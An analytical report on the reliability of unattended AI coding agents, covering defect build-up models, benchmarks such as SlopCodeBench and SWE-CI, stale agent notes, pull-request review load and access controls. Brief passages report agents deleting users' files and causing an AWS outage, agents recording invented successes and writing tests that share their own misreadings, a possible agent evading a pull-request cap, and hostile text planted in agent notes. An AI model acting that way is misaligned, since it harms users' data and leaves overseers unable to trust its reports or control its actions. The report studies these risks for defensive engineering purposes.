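METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

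Half of the attempts at a task of that length still fail, which is a lot for a job that nobody watches. If errors came at a steady rate throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

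Real errors are less evenly spread across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A nightly job that retries failed tasks would therefore sometimes succeed on the mixed third but waste tokens on the third that always fails.

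METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work because they are self-contained and software can score them. Results from inside the AI companies are lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the companies' internal figures with a benchmark-based estimate of a 26.7-hour time horizon at 80 per cent success. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

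The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation from a different index, not a METR measurement, so the ratios are rough. If the error rate were steady, agents with 46 per cent success on three-hour tasks would have 80 per cent success on tasks of about 50 minutes. The 12-minute figure is much shorter, which suggests that agents fail at some tasks even though they are short, and splitting work into small pieces won't help with those.

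The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

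### A model of hidden defects

The important quantity is the number of hidden defects, meaning mistakes in the code that nobody has noticed yet. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how it can change from run to run.

Suppose each run has a 5 per cent chance of adding a hidden defect, and people and agents together repair 1 per cent of the existing defects per run. The number of hidden defects grows at first because there are few to repair. It levels off at 5, where repairs remove an average of 0.05 defects per run, the same rate at which new ones are added.

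Defects can also cause new ones. An agent may copy a faulty function, or write code that depends on its wrong result. If each existing defect raises the chance of a new one by 0.005 per run, the stock settles at 10 instead of 5. With *a* for the chance of a new defect in clean code, *b* for the effect of each existing defect and *r* for the repair rate:

settled stock = *a* / (*r* − *b*)

If *b* reaches *r*, existing defects cause new ones as fast as repairs remove old ones, and the number of defects grows without limit. The table shows results for code that starts clean, with one run every weeknight.

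| Effect of each existing defect (*b*) | After 3 months | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.010 | 3.3 | 13.0 | No limit |
| 0.015 | 3.8 | 26.6 | No limit |

After three months, the four cases are hard to tell apart, even if you could count the hidden defects. After a year, the worst case has almost six times as many hidden defects as the best, so three months without obvious problems is weak evidence that a job can be left unattended.

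When existing defects cause further ones, repairing defects faster helps more than introducing fewer of them. In the second row, halving the chance of a new defect would lower the long-run number of defects from 10 to 5, while doubling the repair rate would lower it to 3.3.

In this model, running a job more often can also increase the stock of defects. If people make all the repairs and fix 1 per cent of the defects per day, going from one run a day to five cuts the repair rate per run to 0.2 per cent. The stock would then settle at 25 instead of 5 without breeding, and would keep growing with the breeding effect of 0.005 per run.

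### Agents that build on their own code

Errors pass from one run to the next most obviously through the code itself. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or their results.

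In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python rules throughout the program at the start has to rewrite much of it later, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can add rules for the new ones.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every new test at 28.1 per cent of checkpoints, but it passed both the new tests and all the earlier ones at only 14.8 per cent. The gap includes features that later changes broke and features that had never worked and that the agent didn't repair.

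The researchers also measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complex functions. They scored each function by multiplying its cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its length in lines. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each added condition. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function scores 160, and the small ones score 20 each, or 200 together. The program's erosion is 160 out of 360, or about 0.44.

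Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' attempts, compared with 53 per cent of 473 Python repository histories. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, largely by repeating nearly identical code for each new option. The average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times from the first to the last. Tangled code may explain part of that increase, but a larger program also takes more reading.

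Newer models did not always write cleaner code:

| Model | Checkpoints passed, including earlier tests | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 |

The human repositories averaged 0.34. OpenAI's models improved on both measures and Anthropic's improved on neither, but both companies have since released stronger models. The comparison with the human repositories is rough, because the agents were adding whole features to small new programs, while the repositories ranged from hobby projects to major frameworks.

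### Agents that maintain existing code

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts agents on code written by people. In each of its 100 tasks, agents get an old version of a real Python project and try to make it pass the tests of a later version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code. Separate software then reruns the tests. A task ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds.

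The main measure of damage is the regression, a test that used to pass and now fails. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. These rates can be low even when regressions are rare in any one round, because a single regression counts against the whole task. If each of 20 independent rounds had a 7 per cent chance of a regression, only about a quarter of tasks would be free of them.

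Chen and colleagues also conclude that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the rounds go on. The evidence for this is weak. Frequency rose with the number of rounds for 12 of the 20 models, and a fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The size of regressions fell for 11 of the 20, which is even closer to half.

On the tasks they solved, all 20 models also scored worse than the human developers on the maintainability index, a common measure that combines complexity with other features of the code. However, 15 of the models did better than the developers on a check of formatting and naming. The agents also changed fewer lines than people had. The researchers interpret the extra human lines as an investment in better structure, but some may belong to other work from the same 233 days that the tests didn't cover.

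*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later public release of SWE-CI with 226 tasks, so scores on that release may not be comparable with the original ones. Orlanski and colleagues also cite *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test that chains agents' code across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

These experiments show that agents often leave code in a worse state and that old failures persist. This makes it plausible that *b*, the chance that one defect causes another, is positive. But none of the experiments measures *b*, so they don't show whether it is larger or smaller than the repair rate of a real project.

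### Notes that go stale

An agent's notes for later runs can be wrong from the start or become wrong over time. Suppose an agent writes in March that the payment tests fail because of a network fault and that later runs can ignore the failures. The team repairs the network in April. In May, a real bug makes the same tests fail, and the agent ignores the failures because of the note.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and describes several ways old records cause trouble. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. Shortening notes can remove the exact name or date that a later action needs. An agent may also save the steps that solved one problem and repeat them where they no longer fit.

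These descriptions don't include estimates of how often the hazards occur in scheduled coding jobs. In one real case, Wu's assistant went silent for 13 hours when an agent saved notes in the wrong file. False reports make the problem worse, since a later run may treat an invented success in the notes as fact. A stranger may also have planted hostile text in the notes.

The survey found more research on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or removing it. A note is easier to repair if it records when the agent wrote it, which version of the code it describes and what evidence supports it. The March note could say "12 March, payment tests, connection refused by the test server". If the agent got a different error message in May, it would then have a reason to investigate. Deleting a bad note isn't always enough, because a summary made from it may still be stored elsewhere.

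### Instructions that agents help rewrite

A mistake in a job's instructions affects every run that follows them. In the defect model, a bad rule raises *a*, the chance of a new defect in clean code. If *a* doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the settled stock of defects also doubles. A good rule can lower *a* by as much.

The weekly workflow described earlier, in Microsoft's Azure/azure-dev repository, looks for repeated requests in reviewers' comments on merged pull requests and proposes improvements to the repository's instructions for Copilot. According to Khelifi and colleagues, one of the rules it drafted in August 2026 was for the agent to reject command-line flags that the program would otherwise ignore. Another was to remove passwords and other credentials from web addresses before printing the addresses in logs.

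Each rule turns a correction reviewers had been making by hand into a standing instruction for Copilot. If Copilot follows them, reviewers can spend their time on other problems. A maintainer refined the rules before they took effect.

The method creates rules only from mistakes that reviewers comment on, so an agent can make the same subtle mistake in ten pull requests without prompting a new rule. If reviewers share a mistaken belief, the workflow may turn it into an instruction. Khelifi and colleagues don't report whether the new rules reduced later corrections. A team could find out by counting comments about ignored flags for a few months before and after the change.

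Extra rules also have drawbacks. Orlanski and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt, one listing bad habits to avoid and one requiring a written plan. Together they raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1 per cent and slightly lowered the share of checkpoints that passed. With GPT 5.5, the list of bad habits cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the pass rate fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. An agent that keeps adding rules should therefore sometimes propose removing one.

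### When repeated runs repair the damage

Running agents repeatedly can also improve code. In SWE-CI, agents made the most progress in the first four rounds, as they used each set of test failures to decide what to do next. Strong models often finished well before the 20-round limit, while weaker models tended to use all their rounds without finishing, so extra runs did not make up for using a weaker model. Within each company's range, newer models always scored higher, and those released in 2026 brought the largest improvements.

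AI tools also help repair errors in working projects. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to code that agents had written. In curl, scans with AI tools led to hundreds of fixes, many of them to code that people had written. A new run can also find errors that the last one missed.

Of the two main experiments, SWE-CI gave its agents test failures after every round, while SlopCodeBench gave its agents none. The experiments also differ in other ways, including whose code the agents started from, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, an agent is unlikely to repair a defect if nothing reveals it.

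In the model, the stock of defects stays under control over repeated runs if the repair rate stays above the breeding effect. In a real project, the repair rate depends on whether tests and reviewers can detect the defects and whether the job uses some of its runs to fix them. A job that only adds features adds to *a* and *b* but hardly to *r*. Holloran's system, which repairs failing code before it starts new work, has a much better chance of keeping defects under control.

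An average repair rate can be misleading, however. Suppose half of the new defects make a test fail and agents repair 10 per cent of these per run, while the other half pass every test and people find only 0.1 per cent of them per run. Ignoring breeding, the visible defects settle at 0.25 and the invisible ones at 25. After a year of weeknight runs, about 6 invisible defects have built up, although the test results look excellent.

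Teams can reduce the risk of errors building up between runs by adding evidence that doesn't come from the same agent. A test based on a customer's complaint is more likely to expose a wrong assumption than one the agent wrote to match its own code.

### Fresh sessions, clean-up and rollback

Starting each run in a fresh session discards the previous run's confused reasoning, abandoned plans and misread files. In SlopCodeBench, every checkpoint started in a new container (an isolated copy of the working environment) with no earlier conversation, yet erosion still rose in 77 per cent of the attempts. The agent still inherited the code and the earlier decisions built into it. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test continuing conversations for comparison, so fresh sessions may still be better. However, an agent in a fresh session loses the reasons behind earlier choices unless somebody has written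 them down.

A regular **clean-up run** repairs existing code, for example by splitting up a long function or merging duplicates, and adds no features. If every twentieth run were a clean-up that removed a fifth of the hidden defects, the stock in the case where it settles at 10 would instead stay at around 3. But clean-up also changes code, so it can introduce defects. If each clean-up introduced one, the stock would stay between 6 and 7. If each introduced two, the stock would stay at 10, the same as without clean-up.

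The experiments tested prompts about quality, not separate clean-up runs. In SlopCodeBench, the prompts made the code cleaner from the start, but it generally deteriorated as fast as it did without them. The one exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints when it was given the list of bad habits. In dotnet/runtime, Copilot had its highest success rate on clean-up work. Scheduled clean-up is therefore worth trying, but nobody has shown that it keeps a codebase healthy for years. A team that tries it could count the very complex functions each month and check whether the trend changes.

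Git makes it easy to return code to an earlier version, but somebody first has to notice the problem and work out when it began. If a defect has been there for 60 runs, restoring the version from before it would also discard 60 runs of mostly good work. Reverting only the faulty change avoids that loss, unless later code depends on it. Small pull requests help because reverting one discards less useful work. Projects seldom explicitly revert merged changes, so there is little evidence of how well this works for old defects.

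Notes and instructions are harder to roll back completely. Ding and colleagues found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. If the Azure team decided that one of its new rules was wrong, it could edit the instruction file in a minute, but the code Copilot had written under the rule would remain, as would any notes based on it. To find these, the team would need a record of which version of the instructions each run used. A job can record this by adding the instruction file's commit identifier to every pull request. The team can then search for changes made while the rule was in force.

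## Reviewing the changes, and what happens when nobody does

Review is the last chance to stop a mistake before later runs build on it. Suppose a nightly job changes the payment code to retry failed charges. A reviewer might spot a defect, such as customers paying twice if the first charge goes through late. The reviewer might also know that the team doesn't want the change because its bank has asked it not to retry. A colleague who has read the change may remember it months later, when someone has to find out why duplicate charges are appearing.

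Reviewers have never been especially good at finding deep defects. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites older studies at Microsoft in which review comments were mostly about style, small improvements and intent, and the main benefits were shared knowledge and more maintainable code. When a scheduled job finds its own tasks, it matters more that reviewers judge whether anybody wants the change.

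Teams use four main arrangements for review. The table applies them to a job that opens twelve pull requests a night, each of which takes a person 15 minutes to read.

| Arrangement | Reading time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | 3 hours | Reviewers fall behind |
| A person reads what a model flags | 1 hour, if it flags four | Nobody reads the errors the model misses |
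| A model reviews alone | None | The model's misses get through, and nobody learns the code |
| Changes merge once tests pass | None | Errors that no test covers get through |

A team can also mix them, for example by merging spelling corrections once the tests pass and having a person read every change to the login code.

### Twelve pull requests and two hours

Suppose the job opens twelve pull requests a day, and two reviewers each have an hour a day to read them. If each pull request takes 15 minutes, they read eight a day and leave four unread. After 20 working days, the backlog is 80. If the reviewers take the oldest first, a pull request opened then waits ten working days. Even if the team switched the job off, the reviewers would need ten working days to clear the backlog.

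Pull requests also get harder to merge while they wait. Other changes reach the main branch, so an old pull request may conflict with newer code and need more work and a second review. Reviewing the newest first avoids this for recent changes but means some older ones never get reviewed.

Alternatively, the reviewers could cut reading time to 10 minutes per pull request and get through all twelve. The harm depends on how many more defects they miss. Suppose one pull request in ten has a defect, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of defects in 15 minutes but only 50 per cent in 10. They would let 0.32 defects a day into the main code if they read eight pull requests carefully, and 0.6 if they read all twelve quickly. The team would merge about 50 per cent more changes and nearly twice as many defects.

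The faster schedule also leaves no time to catch up on missed reviews. Twelve pull requests at 10 minutes each fill both reviewers' hours exactly, so if one reviewer takes a day off, six go unread.

### What reviewers do when volume rises

Teams seem to accept both longer waits for review and less thorough reading of the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at an unnamed software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as created by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

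| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests, but not enough to keep up with the increase. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

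After June 2025, the AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to merge, once He and colleagues had adjusted for author, month and size. They didn't go through more rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8 per cent more rounds than human-written code.

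The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly under lighter review at the company, and developers didn't seem to follow AI-written changes with extra bug fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Slow damage is harder to rule out, because these measures miss outages, unnoticed defects and code that becomes harder to change. The good and bad cases in the defect model described earlier also looked much alike for the first few months.

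*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual reviewers become more lenient with experience. The study used data from the first seven months of 2025 on 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Approval rates for human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

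Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers see many harmless changes and stop looking closely. But agents also improved during 2025, so their work may have deserved more approvals. The fall in comments doesn't settle the question, because reviewers have less to write when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Distinguishing the two explanations would require counting the defects in the approved changes.

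On public GitHub, human review of agents' work may have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share was near 14 per cent, about the same as for human pull requests. However, for 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Similarly, the owner of a scheduled job didn't write the code but may share any mistaken assumption in the prompt.

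The choice of projects matters as much as the definition. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Kraishan in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent, and people took part in reviewing only 16 per cent. But in repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the ag, ents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the humans'. So most of the apparent neglect came from projects that are missing from the human sample. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work in the shared repositories were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check. A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because an owner can read a change and merge it without commenting.

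In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78 per cent of developers thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent thought it had made them faster. But the survey did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with reviews, possibly because overloaded teams are the ones that adopt it.

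### Pull requests that only agents reviewed

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, April 2026) provides the most direct comparison of human and agent reviewers. The study started with 3,109 agent-written pull requests that had review comments, then compared outcomes among the 2,456 whose comments carried no formal decision, such as an approval or a request for changes.

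| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

In the groups where both people and agents reviewed changes, projects merged between 61 and 68 per cent of them. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not replace them. That may be good advice, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the reviewer, because people choose which changes to review. Review agents usually run automatically, while a person's comment is a sign that somebody is interested in the change.

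An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose maintainers want 500 of 1,000 pull requests, and they merge 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, whatever reviewers write. If people comment on 60 per cent of the wanted pull requests and 20 per cent of the others, the merge rate is 65 per cent for pull requests with human comments and 40 per cent for those without. The gap is 25 percentage points, slightly more than in the study, even though the reviewers had no effect.

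The study counted only people who left comments on the code, so a maintainer could have read an "agent-only" pull request and merged it without commenting. Merge rate is also a poor measure of a reviewer, because a reviewer that correctly advises against merging bad changes will lower it.

Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that noisy comments are one reason for the lower merge rate. They searched the agents' comments on the 98 closed pull requests for words related to serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws. In 60 per cent of those pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments raised such a problem. But they didn't apply the test to the 127 merged pull requests, where the comments might have been just as noisy. The largest group, 36 of the 98, had comments from GitHub's security bot, which mostly posts alerts from conventional scanners, so the results may not apply to current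 language models.

A fairer test would assign similar pull requests at random to a person or a model and count the defects found afterwards.

### The case for ending routine human review

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argued in June 2026 that coding agents have made most human review unnecessary. Agents can check every change against the whole codebase and its history, enforce a consistent style, and write explanations for anyone who wants to understand the code. Monperrus thinks they now do all of this at least as well as people, and at lower cost.

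Monperrus calls the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must review it, a dead end for two reasons. Reviewers can rarely find the subtle errors in a long and plausible change, so approval becomes a formality. The review queue also grows with the agents' output, which puts reviewers under more pressure to approve quickly. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and they find fewer defects in that time as agents catch more of them first.

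Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person is legally responsible, but would let an agent alone approve ordinary features, bug fixes and updates.

The growth in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied supports the complaint that review is a formality. The evidence that agents are a good replacement is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on benchmarks in which agents fix bugs that were already reported, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported problems. Models have improved much since many of those tests, so agents may be more capable now than the cited evidence shows. But Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, which is inconsistent with the scans that gave different findings for the same code.

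**Shared blind spots.** If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of defects and their mistakes are independent, 4 per cent get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses are defects that neither can see, the figure rises to about 11 per cent, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would never bring it below 10 per cent. Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write, and recommends reviewers based on different models or trained for security. This should help, but Contrast Security's vote among models from three companies still confirmed many false positives. A reviewer that sees the original bug report also has a better chance of catching a misreading than one that sees only the author's summary.

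**Tests by the same agent.** Suppose a bug report asks for free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the agent reads this as more than £50. It writes the condition that way, along with a test checking that a £50 order is charged for delivery. The test contains the same mistake and passes, as some of Copilot's tests did in dotnet/runtime. If changes are merged automatically once tests pass, the agent has in effect approved its own reading of the report.

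An agent can't apologise to a customer, explain a decision to a regulator or be on call the following night. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release, with human approval where the law requires a named person. Many open-source projects are stricter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes policies that generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. A scheduled job's pull request may carry the job owner's name even if the owner was asleep when the agent opened it. If such changes can merge without review, the team should decide beforehand who will watch them go live and undo them if necessary.

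Monperrus underestimates how hard shared knowledge is to replace. An agent can write a clear explanation of every change, but nobody has to read it. Mandatory review is supposed to ensure that at least one person has looked at the code, though the rise in silent approvals suggests this benefit may already be shrinking.

### Companies that let a model approve changes

Some companies already merge some of their code without human review. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that more than 19 per cent of pull requests in the company's two main codebases merge with no human reviewer. Separate agents check the description, the logic, the safety of the change and whether the code matches the description.

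When Intercom tested the system on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line change to some text. The engineers assumed this was a false alarm, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A person reading only the changed line would probably have approved it.

The system does not approve large changes, and engineers can always ask for a human review. The person who ships a change must still watch it in production and be ready to undo it. Intercom records every approval and consulted its auditors before expanding the system.

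In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, Intercom reverted none of those the AI approved. Even with a true revert rate of 2 per cent, there would be a 13 per cent chance of seeing no reverts in 100 changes. Intercom also reports revert rates of 0.53 per cent for AI-written back-end code and 5.39 per cent for human-written code. These rates compare AI and human authors rather than reviewers, and people may have kept the riskier changes for themselves. Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 per cent while deployments doubled, but the company was also changing many other practices. It had set a target of doubling productivity within a year, as had the unnamed company studied by He and colleagues, so the two accounts may not be independent.

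Customer.io, which makes messaging software, reports a similar result. Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the company's first 500 AI-approved pull requests caused no production incidents, and that the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. This makes an incident rate above about 0.6 per cent unlikely, but with a rate of one in 500, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no incidents in 500 pull requests.

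Most of the other measured results concern speed or how people respond to comments. Atlassian reports that Rovo Dev, a model-based reviewer it sells, shortened the pull request cycle by 30.8 per cent. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large analysis in which developers acted on 60 per cent of review comments from humans but 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of those from review agents. Developers may ignore a correct comment, so these rates don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that many of the agents' comments were of little use.

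These results support trying model approval for small, reversible changes. They come from companies where engineers monitored each release, so a job that merges and deploys at two in the morning would need someone on call or automatic rollback.

### Outages and the return of human checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is the clearest case of a company adding human review after an incident involving an AI agent. In December 2025, its cost-reporting service, Cost Explorer, was interrupted. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to The Stack. Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and says the same thing could happen with any tool or a manual action. Among other safeguards, the company introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The two accounts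 are compatible, because the permissions let the agent cause damage and nobody checked the action first.

The evidence from Amazon's retail website is more disputed. In March 2026, the site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes press reports that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor before somebody removed the reference. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

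Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It says that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Code review might not have caught this, since the faulty information came from a document that people trusted.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon that covered 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to all changes, whether people or AI wrote them. The reset suggests Amazon wanted more human checking on its critical systems, but it doesn't show that unreviewed AI code had caused the outages.

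*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey in which four in five organisations had experienced outages because of AI code. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, in which 94 per cent rated AI code as better than human code at the time of review, but 78 per cent reported more production incidents traceable to it. The same post cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which show a 31.3 per cent rise in changes merged without review. New Relic sells monitoring software, and Faros AI sells analytics for software teams. As paddo points out, neither company links individual changes to later failures, so the unreviewed changes may not be the ones that caused the incidents.

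Two large outages in November 2026 also had no known link to AI. Microsoft's office services failed for about a day, and the US aviation authority stopped departures for more than four hours. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, attributes each to a routine change that caused a problem the existing safeguards neither detected nor contained. AI had an indirect role in other outages that month. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some hurried patches for security flaws found by AI caused system failures. A team whose nightly scan finds serious flaws may face the same pressure to skip reviewing the fixes.

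### Limiting the queue and protecting risky files

A cap on open pull requests stops the queue from growing. If the cap is eight, the job in the earlier example can't open a ninth until somebody merges or closes one. Two reviewers can read eight in a day, so none should wait long. The remaining tasks stay in the backlog as issues, which can't conflict with anyone's code. The job should check the cap before it starts an agent, so that the team doesn't pay for changes nobody has time to read.

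Stuck pull requests still count toward the cap. If the cap is eight and three pull requests are waiting for a product decision, the job can open only five more. Moving those three to a separate list solves this, provided the list has a limit too. An agent might also combine several fixes in one pull request to get around the cap, so the team needs to limit the size of each pull request.

The cap limits how much people read, but it doesn't direct them to the changes that matter most. Code hosts such as GitHub can require approval from named people when a change touches certain files. Good candidates are login and payment code, database changes, release scripts and the job's own instructions. Suppose three of the twelve nightly pull requests touch such files and each deserves 30 minutes. The reviewers would spend 90 minutes on those and have time to read two of the other nine.

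File lists miss some risky changes, such as Intercom's one-line text edit. A model that traces a change's effects through the code could flag these for human review, along with changes to the listed files.

Requiring approval does little if the reviewer approves out of habit. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long runs of approvals, though they tested neither.

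The two routine changes that people read each day should be picked at random, because an agent choosing them could leave out the errors it can't detect. If one routine change in twenty is bad, a sample of 40 over 20 working days has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling can't stop the bad changes that nobody reads, but if a reviewer recognises a bad one, the team learns that its automatic checks are letting errors through and can send more of the job's changes to people.

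## What a job may touch, and text written to mislead it

Review works only if the agent's work arrives as a pull request. An agent can also delete a branch, post a password in a public issue or call a cloud service with somebody's login, and these actions take effect before anyone can review them. Nobody is there to approve them during a night run, so the owner has to decide beforehand what the agent can access.

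### Deciding access before the run

The strictest method is a fixed list of allowed tools. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode works this way, and Anthropic recommends it for CI systems and other restricted environments. The agent can read files in its working folder, run read-only commands and use whatever the owner has listed. The software refuses everything else immediately, so the run never waits for approval. For the two o'clock job, the list might contain the test command and the command that pushes a branch.

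Some items on such a list allow more than they seem to. A Python script can delete files or contact a website, so an agent that may run any Python script can do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written their own rules for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were that broad.

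An isolated machine limits the damage a bad command can do. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that its coding agent had deleted their files, in one case almost everything on a Mac. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that OpenAI traced the deletions to sessions with full access to the computer and no isolation. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder. In a container that held only a copy of the repository, the same mistake would have deleted only that copy.

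An agent isolated from the owner's files can still send code to a stranger or misuse a remote service, so the job needs network limits too. By default, Anthropic's cloud jobs can reach a list of common development services, including package registries and cloud providers. If an agent found a cloud provider's access key (a password for programs) in the repository, this list alone might not stop it from using the key.

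A separate account limits what the agent can do in the services it reaches. Holloran's agents, for example, use a GitHub account that can't merge. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person, and short-lived keys that work only for the repository and branch it is working on. If someone hijacks the agent, they can't use those keys to change the company's other code.

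### What Anthropic's jobs get by default

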